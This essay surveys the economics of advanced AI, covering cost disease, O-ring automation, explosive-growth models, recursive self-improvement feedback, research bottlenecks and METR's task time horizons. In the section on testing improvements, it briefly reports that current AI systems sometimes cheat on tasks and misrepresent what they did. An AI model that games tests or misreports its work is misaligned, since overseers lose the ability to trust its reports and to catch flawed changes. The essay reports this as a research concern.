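A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago. Factory workers now produce far more, so their wages have risen, and wages for barbers have also had to rise to keep them from leaving for factory jobs. Haircuts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, in which the parts of an economy that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending.

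Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but each automated task becomes cheap and so accounts for less of total spending. If automated goods make up half of spending and their output grows by 10 per cent a year, they add five percentage points to growth. If their share falls to a tenth, the same output growth adds one point. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time without speeding up growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

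Computers have behaved much as the cost-disease argument predicts. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's estimate that an ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, although its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose to about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent. Computing power became so plentiful that even a vast amount of it earns only a small share of income. The comparison is weaker for AGI, because those computers still needed people to decide what to do with them.

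Jones (2026) calls the scarce tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so this result means only that growth eventually exceeds what the model can describe.

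In the long run, output depends heavily on whether some tasks are always left to people. If AI never automates 5 per cent of tasks but becomes infinitely good at the rest, output rises about 3.6 times, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 per cent, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. Yet in their slower simulation, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years. If that simulation is right, economists could learn almost nothing from decades of ordinary growth about whether an explosion was coming.

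The simulations have some weak points. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to measure how many tasks firms had automated since 1950, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". The slow simulation is also close to a tipping point. Growth explodes if the strength of the feedback between new ideas and automation exceeds 1, and that strength is 0.95 in the slow simulation and about 2 in the fast one.

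Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. On the optimists' side, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites a growth rate of 13 per cent for 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, apparently from a newer version of Jones's paper. It predicts at least 30 per cent instead, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. Economic theory can't settle this dispute because it is about AI's abilities.

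Explosive growth may not require AI to do every task. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that improves as firms collect data. When full automation is possible in the model, it happens slowly, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. For instance, if that share were 10 per cent after ten years and halved each time the number of years doubled, people would still do 1 per cent of tasks after a century. Growth still explodes once firms can also accumulate capital, while wages stagnate.

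### Jobs that fail at one step

In many kinds of work, one bad step spoils the rest, however good they are. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a cook who follows most of the recipe. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of this kind of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986.

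*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the quality of a job as the product of the quality of its tasks. If a worker does each of five tasks at 90 per cent of perfect quality, the quality of the whole is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If machines do four of the tasks perfectly, it rises to 90 per cent, and the worker can spend all her time on the fifth and probably do it better. Raising the quality of her task by one point also now raises the whole by a full point, rather than about two-thirds of a point. Partial automation can therefore increase her pay.

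The model also helps explain why firms may adopt AI in jumps. A machine that does one step at 80 per cent quality would lower overall quality from 59 to 52 per cent, unless the worker used the freed time to improve the other steps. The firm might reasonably reject that machine and later adopt machines for several steps at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, forecasts of job losses based on the average share of a job that AI can do will be too high.

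Workers benefit from this only while they still have a step to do. If AI can also do the fifth step, the same multiplication gives the owner a product of near-perfect quality without any workers.

### When no task needs a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines the long run after AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. He divides work into bottleneck and accessory work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and doing science. Accessory work, which he now calls "supplementary", can stay at the same level without limiting growth. His examples include crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists.

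As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. The number of people is roughly fixed, so any bottleneck that only they worked on would stay the same size while everything else grew, and at some point it would be worth using computers there as well. People therefore couldn't keep some of this work by specialising in what they do relatively well, as countries that trade often do.

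Setting aside accessory work that people keep, output then becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to do what people do, and A is the output from each unit. Before AGI, computers and people multiplied each other's output, so a shortage of people could hold back everything. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up. If H is 100 and Q is also 100, people produce half of all output. If Q rises to 900 they produce 10 per cent, and if it rises to 99,900 they produce 0.1 per cent. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, although what people earn doesn't.

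Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise people could do better by setting up their own economy without it. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if the two economies compete for another scarce resource, such as land.

The fall in labour's share could take a long time to begin. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On those figures, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 people. To match eight billion, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and useful work may need far less computing than a whole brain does.

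In this model, output grows at the same rate as computing power, or somewhat faster if AI also does scientific research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that implies research would add about 0.32 times the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grew by 30 per cent a year, output would therefore grow by roughly 40 per cent. That is extraordinarily fast, but it is not a singularity, in which growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at a particular date. Restrepo rules out a singularity by assuming that computing power grows at a steady rate that the economy doesn't affect. His result would not hold if richer economies built chip factories faster and faster.

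How wages change as AI approaches doing all work depends on whether chips or the knowledge of how to automate tasks is scarce. If developers know how to automate a task but chips are scarce, wages adjust gradually. If chips are plentiful but developers have to discover how to automate each task, workers in the last bottleneck tasks that need humans may earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly. A few human skills could therefore be highly paid even when AI is close to doing everything.

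### Turning output into more workers

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the supply of AI depends on the economy. They offer three arguments for explosive growth (at least 30 per cent a year). The first concerns returns to scale. A country that doubles its factories and workers can roughly double its output. If it also spends part of the extra output on research, its technology improves and its output more than doubles. Because investment can produce AI workers, each round of growth would fund a larger one. This is the feedback loop that Davidson thinks AI could restart.

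Ideas do get harder to find, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* uses this to argue against explosive growth. It cites a study estimating that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant. Erdil and Besiroglu account for this in their model with figures from the same study. Growth still accelerates, as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers without better technology raises output by at least about 60 per cent. A workforce of AI researchers that doubled every year would also provide in one year the increase in research effort that now takes 13.

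Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is that, even without research, an economy can grow explosively just by building more AI workers, if they are cheap enough. They calculate that growth above 30 per cent a year requires each AI worker to cost at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, from the price of chips in 2023 and a guess about the brain's computing power, so a savings rate of 20 per cent would be enough. But if each worker cost $60,000, perhaps because it also needed a robot, the economy would have to save more than half of its output.

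The third argument is about a burst of automation. If AI raised output fivefold and then had no further effect, growth would average about 17 per cent a year if the increase took ten years and 31 per cent if it took six. That would be explosive growth by the definition, but only for a short time.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against high confidence partly because they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Their theory explains why growth sped up when population growth did, but some economists think institutions matter more than the number of workers. If so, a billion AI workers might add less than the same number of people in a well-governed country.

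### Cunningham's calculation

Cunningham's draft gives the simplest version of the argument. He starts with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, assumes their number doubles every year, and treats AI and human labour as interchangeable. He uses the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, in which output is proportional to L^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where L is labour and K is capital, such as buildings and machines. The exponent 2/3 is labour's share of income.

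The draft says that doubling labour raises output by a third each year, but 2^(2/3) is 1.59, so output would rise by about 59 per cent. However, doubling the number of AI workers doesn't double all labour while many people are still working. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American labour force at 165 million, and the table adds Cunningham's AI workers to that figure.

| Year | AI workers (millions) | Total labour (millions) | Growth in labour | Growth in output, with capital fixed |
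|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 265 | | |
| 1 | 200 | 365 | 38% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 565 | 55% | 34% |
| 3 | 800 | 965 | 71% | 43% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,765 | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,365 | 91% | 54% |

So a third happens to be about right for the second year. Over the five years, output rises about 5.4-fold, much less than the tenfold rise that growth of 59 per cent a year would produce, but still unprecedented in economic history.

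Cunningham then argues that capital will grow too, so output will soon double every year. Under the formula, this can eventually happen, but only if capital grows as fast as output. If the country invests a fifth of its output, capital can double in a year only when annual output is roughly four times the value of the whole capital stock. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with output at two-fifths of the capital stock. Builders would also have to build as many factories, power stations and houses every year as already existed, and the formula includes no delays for planning or construction.

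The starting number is also uncertain. Cunningham takes 100 million from the number of chips likely to exist in 2030, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, and so treats one chip as one worker. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure for the brain, but the figures Restrepo cites are 10 to 1,000 times as large. If each AI worker needed 100 chips, the economy would start with one million AI workers and, at one doubling a year, reach 100 million in less than seven years. An error in the starting number therefore matters much less than an error in the doubling time, or in the assumption that AI can replace people at everything.

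### What slow adoption would do

Cunningham's reply to the argument from slow adoption is also numerical. Potential output is what the economy could produce if everyone had fully adopted AI. Suppose that actual output closes half the gap to potential every 20 years, or about 3.5 per cent of it each year. If potential output grows at a continuous rate g and k is the rate at which the gap closes (ln 2 / 20, or 0.035), then after t years actual output is

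(k × e^(gt) + g × e^(−kt)) / (g + k)

times its starting level.

| Yearly growth in potential | Potential after 10 years | Actual after 5 years | Actual after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 times | 1.01 times | 1.05 times |
| 30% | 14 times | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 59% | 102 times | 1.5 times | 7.7 times |
| 100% | 1,024 times | 2.3 times | 49 times |

If potential output doubles every year and adoption is slow, actual output settles at about a twentieth of potential. Once that ratio is stable, actual output also doubles every year. Cunningham says this would happen from the fifth year, which is slightly early, because output would grow by only 64 per cent in the sixth year and take a few more years to approach doubling.

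This result depends mostly on the assumption that potential output doubles. If it grew by 30 per cent instead, output would still more than double in a decade, which would be remarkable, but growth over the first five years would be only about 3 per cent a year.

The results also depend on how the lag is modeled. Closing a fixed share of the gap means that adoption speeds up without limit as the gap widens. In the tenth year of the fastest case, firms would add more than 20 times the original economy's output. If each improvement instead took a fixed 20 years to reach production, AI would add nothing for 20 years, and output would then double every year. Real adoption probably falls between the two, because larger rewards make people hurry, but there is a limit to how quickly a hospital can change its procedures.

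### Land, law, taste and robots

The economist Matt Clancy debated Besiroglu about explosive growth in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. Cunningham summarises Clancy's three objections as slow automation of tasks, bottlenecks from experiments and bottlenecks from regulation. The first concerns only when AGI arrives, which Cunningham leaves aside. Even gradual automation could matter a great deal, and Cunningham cites a 2025 estimate by Wiseman that it would make growth 3 to 9 per cent higher a year for two decades. The other two objections would apply even to AI that could do everything people do.

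Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who expect land, energy or minerals to stop an explosion seldom say at what level. The elasticity formula gives a rough answer. Suppose that fixed inputs account for 5 per cent of costs and all other inputs become unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could approach 20 times its old level, enough for about 11 years of growth at 30 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling would be 3.6 times, or about five years. Natural resources could therefore end an explosion early, but they are unlikely to prevent one from starting. Restrepo also expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy somewhat, for example by helping to master fusion.

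Regulation could stop an explosion at any level, and Erdil and Besiroglu regard it as a serious objection. They reply that restrictions would generally have to be lasting and worldwide, even as the cost of training AI kept falling. Cunningham expects the reward for evading restrictions to grow, and it could become huge. If potential output doubled every year and the law held growth to 3 per cent, output would be less than one seven-hundredth of its potential after ten years. But voters may not miss goods they have never had, and a few governments control much of the world's chip supply. Regulation is probably the strongest reason to think AGI might exist without explosive growth.

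Some people would prefer a human teacher or therapist even if AI were as good. Cunningham replies that people have spent two centuries replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI worked as well as a team of the world's best, knew its patient perfectly and never tired. Both replies are plausible for most services, but neither covers someone who wants a human priest or tennis opponent.

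Such tastes could hold down measured growth without holding down production, because statisticians weight each good by what people spend on it. If machine-made goods became so cheap that people spent 90 per cent of their income on one another's company and services, then doubling the output of everything else in a year, including houses and medicines, would add only about 10 per cent to GDP. Some of the disagreement about whether growth would "explode" is therefore about how to measure it.

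Robots pose a separate problem, because software may reach human level long before machines can do plumbing or nurse the sick. Restrepo avoids this problem by assuming that computers can control whatever machinery the work needs, and Cunningham includes robots in his definition of AGI. Without capable robots, the better guide is the calculation for cognitive work, in which unlimited AI raises output by between about a fifth and a half at the elasticities that most studies support. Millions of AI engineers could then work on robots, and a good robot would have an enormous market. But they would still have to test each design on real pipes and patients, and then build enough robots to replace human workers.

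## Whether AI can speed up its own development without end

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this doesn't follow, because even if AI took over all AI research, progress could slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last or if some other input ran short.

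Later writers have tried to work out when Good's conclusion would hold. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered an intelligence explosion driven only by better software, without new chips. Software gives the fastest feedback because a company can put an improved AI to work on the next version almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years to make. In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a more general model, in which several kinds of research and the wider economy can speed one another up.

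These writers mean different things by an explosion. For Cunningham and colleagues, it is a singularity, in which AI's abilities become infinite. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for years of progress happening in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues also define a weaker condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. Most of the argument is about whether AI could meet this weaker condition, and for how long.

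### The feedback model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half as much computing. Let R be the amount of research. The yearly growth rate of A is then proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β).

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers raise the growth rate by 52 per cent. They don't double it, because some of them repeat each other's work.
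- β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows in step with A, because in the model, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is more than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of cumulative research produces.

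Software efficiency has recently tripled about once a year, or doubled about every seven and a half months. The table starts from that pace.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for all doublings, if the first takes 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 11% longer | No limit |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 9.4 years (15 times the first) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% shorter | 2.2 years (3.4 times the first) |

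In the last two rows, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so each date only marks a point by which the model must have stopped being accurate.

Even with r above 1, progress can speed up slowly. In the middle row, it takes about eight and a half years to reach ten times its starting speed, and by then software would have to be ten billion times as efficient. In the bottom row, the same speed-up takes under two years and needs only a hundredfold gain in efficiency. If λ were 0.51, barely above β, the doublings would take about 90 years in total. The value of r alone doesn't determine the pace. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, r is 1.2, as in the middle row, but the doublings finish in about half the time.

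The model also allows doublings to become arbitrarily short. The philosopher Toby Ord questions this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, however clever its builders are. If the first generation doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on, then efficiency is 1,024 times the original after one year and about 69 billion times after two. Efficiency grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

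The model also treats λ and β as constants, though either could change as software improves. It treats efficiency as one quantity, whereas AI may help with some parts of the software much more than others. If two steps in training each use half of the computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, efficiency doubles and then stops improving until AI can help with the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

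The table's third omission is that a huge new workforce might speed up progress immediately. The table starts progress at today's pace on the day AI takes over. If automation instead made progress five times as fast at once, the middle row would reach ten times today's pace in about 11 months rather than eight and a half years. For the first few years, the size of this initial jump could matter more than r.

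### Ideas that get harder to find

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) found that keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found a similar pattern in farming and medicine, and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. People who doubt that AI progress will accelerate often cite this result.

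It is weaker evidence for them than it looks. An 18-fold increase in research is just over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the same four decades or so. Each doubling of research therefore came with roughly five doublings of the technology, which would make r about 5. Chip progress still didn't explode, because better chips did not produce more chip engineers, whom companies had to find and train.

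AI researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one of these companies already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI can match them and costs about as much to run as today's systems.

However, a million copies may all try the same idea, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The model represents these limits with λ. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, but if it is 0.35, only 11 times as fast. Philip Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued in July 2026 that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research. Nobody has measured λ near the scale of a million researchers, since no company has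 had that many working on one problem.

### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Experiments already use most research computing. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of models it released, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips doesn't, each researcher gets a smaller share for experiments.

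Whether AI can keep speeding up its own development depends partly on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies' spending on staff and computing to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. One of their two methods suggested that research labor could readily replace computing, and the other suggested that it could not.

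In the first version, the input is the total amount of computing. Over the years studied, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if they could easily substitute one for the other. On this estimate, a shortage of computing need not stop an explosion, because AI researchers could make up for it.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. These models have grown enormously, and a company with a thousand times as much computing can run no more full-size experiments than before if its largest model takes a thousand times as much to train. Full-size experiments became more expensive even though each unit of computing became cheaper, yet companies didn't replace experiments with researchers. That suggests research needs both, so extra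 researchers would soon add little without more experiments.

The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Chan and colleagues find evidence on both sides. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones, and AI might find better ways of doing so. With the number of chips fixed, the largest models would also stop growing, so a company could keep running as many full-size experiments as before, though it couldn't run more of them to match its extra researchers.

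Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms had improved training efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but by only 1.5 for small ones. If better algorithms inherently need more computing power, the supply of chips would soon limit an acceleration driven by software alone. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for methods that don't need more.

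### Chips, money and data

More chips would ease the shortage, and companies are adding them quickly. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Most of this growth comes from spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year, while investment in computing hardware has multiplied by about 2.5. At that rate, a $100 billion budget would reach almost $10 trillion after five years, roughly a third of what the United States now produces annually. Unless AI makes the economy much larger, spending can't keep growing this fast for long.

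AI could also help design better chips. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But a chip designer has to wait for a factory to make the chip, and the factory needs machines, materials and power. Data centres also face local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The hardware feedback loop could therefore be powerful, but will almost certainly be slower than the software one.

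Even a software-only loop involves delays, because training a leading model can take three months or more, and researchers may have to wait that long to see how well a new design works. They can shorten the wait by training an existing model further or by finding methods that reach the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. This matters because, by Ord's argument, a minimum training time would rule out infinite growth, though not very fast growth.

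Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also be unable to provide useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting a model make many attempts and training it on the successful ones. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI can change a training program, run it and check whether the program got faster. It suits biology less, because each attempt may need weeks in a laboratory. A shortage of data is therefore less likely to stop AI from getting better at AI research than at medicine.

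### Knowing whether a change is an improvement

An AI that redesigns itself must test whether the new version is better. It can time a program in minutes, but it may need a large training run to test whether a new architecture (the basic design of a model) works well. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources. The changes with the largest effects could therefore still depend on slower and more expensive research.

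Tests can also mislead, because a company that keeps whichever version scores highest may get an AI that is better at the test but no better at the work. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they did, so the company can't rely on an AI's account of an experiment. If AI researchers accept a bad change and build on it, later versions could have the same fault.

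Efficiency is easier to check than intelligence. Anyone can choose an old model and measure how long it takes to train another that predicts text equally well. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, that time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. AI researchers could keep reducing such training times with little dispute about whether they had succeeded, but training a model equivalent to GPT-2 faster doesn't make it more capable.

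For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. An AI might then find faster ways to train its successors but still be unable to work out why a batch of brake levers cracked. They add that progress in narrow abilities could spill over into broad ones, for instance if a narrow system found a way for AI to learn from very few examples while people were using it.

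A deeper version of this worry is that AI may face an "abstraction barrier", though this is still mostly a conjecture. Today's models learn mostly from what people have written, so they start with human concepts. They may be able to combine these concepts in new ways but not replace them when a field needs different ones. If so, self-improvement might stop at the limits of human concepts. However, Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in efficiency to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. An AI behind such a barrier could still make small changes, and training on the results of its own actions might give it some concepts that no one had written down.

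### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a long acceleration. The hypothesis requires AI to keep improving itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people, and he argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence. He thinks the evidence favours the opposite view because ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up the whole process, and physical limits restrict how much hardware can improve. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in computer chess.

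The first of these reasons is incomplete, because ideas got harder to find in chip research while r stayed well above 1. His point about the burden of proof is more persuasive. Genewein and colleagues, who take self-improvement seriously, agree with him that sustained growth towards a singularity is a strong assumption. They expect frictions to eventually bend the curve into an S shape, as usually happens in nature. A value of r measured while software became a few hundred times as efficient is poor evidence about what will happen after it becomes a billion times as efficient. In the middle row of the table, progress becomes really fast only after gains that large.

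The claim that general AI is an exception could still hold if the growth eventually stopped, though. In the bottom row, seven more doublings take about two years and make progress over 11 times as fast. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 halved more than nine times in seven years. An acceleration that ended after another seven doublings could still produce AI able to do most research, and Thorstad's arguments are much weaker against that possibility.

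His point about linear gains fits the current data quite well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, rises by about the same number of points each time the computing power used to train a model doubles. But a steady rise in scores could still speed up AI development if each extra point made AI sufficiently more useful for research.

### Two papers from September 2026

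Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point on the index would have to raise research effort to keep progress at the same pace. They assumed that the supply of chips stays fixed and that r is about 1, because software efficiency and research input had each roughly tripled every year. Each doubling of software efficiency then has to double research effort. They also assumed that doubling software efficiency raises the index as much as doubling training compute does, which is about 4.5 points. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, so that 4.5 points roughly double it.

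Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models to see whether this was happening. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero, while in a later survey Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points would raise research effort by nearly half, not double it. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is too high, and that total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity because it also depends on computing. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but was getting stronger.

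The 9 per cent is an average, and recent points may be worth more than earlier ones. If the first eight points raised productivity by 40 per cent in total and the last eight did the rest, each recent point would be worth 14 per cent. The value of r is also uncertain. Published estimates of yearly gains in efficiency range from about 2.5 times for part of the training process to ten times for all of it. If research input tripled each year, r would be between about 0.8 and 2.1. It could also be lower, because research input may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for coding rose 100-fold in six months. In a July note for the testing organisation METR, two researchers who co-wrote the paper called the estimates in an earlier version "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR,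 2026).

Chan and colleagues are more confident that an explosion could happen. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after AI took over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as it is now within about 18 months.

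This result can't come from r alone, because the middle row of the table also has an r of 1.2 but takes eight and a half years to speed up as much. It must also depend on how large λ and β are, or on how much faster progress becomes on the day AI takes over. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary, that the data on experiments are mixed, and that nobody knows which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

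The two papers' conclusions are closer than they seem. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham's paper and accept that the gains from AI had not yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. The result depends heavily on r. If r is 1.2, each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 13 per cent, and the rough estimate of 9 per cent is too low. If r is 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, and the gains from AI may already have passed it. The papers are not fully independent. Whitfill helped write Cunningham's paper and produce the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use, and Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both Chan's paper and the 2026 model it relies on. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about how much research AI already does, but they work for companies that are trying to automate it.

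## What tests and experiments show about breadth and bottlenecks

The exception claim depends on AI being able to do many kinds of work and finish it without getting stuck. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, give evidence about how many kinds of task a system can do and how hard those tasks can be. Most evidence about getting stuck comes from experiments in which researchers give AI a larger piece of work and see which part fails. In 2026 AI did far better on the benchmarks than in the experiments, although some of the experiments used much older models.

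### How METR builds the time horizon

The best-known benchmark result is METR's time horizon, which summarises how difficult a task an AI can complete. METR measures difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so one with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. Each AI then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results,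 which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

- P is the chance that the AI completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the 50 per cent horizon, because P is one half when t equals h.
- b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8, and it can be far shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply that b was about 0.58. On the same curve, the 99 per cent horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and the curve is unreliable that far from the data. But METR expects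 horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability.

As in the O-ring theory, failures compound when nobody checks the work. An AI that does each task correctly 80 per cent of the time gets ten in a row right only about 11 per cent of the time.

Running the AI again helps only if its failures are random, and many are not. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts could complete some of the tasks with mixed results, but the tasks it always failed would still need a person or a better model.

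### Where the horizon stands

The figures up to February 2026 in the table below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Release | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
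| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

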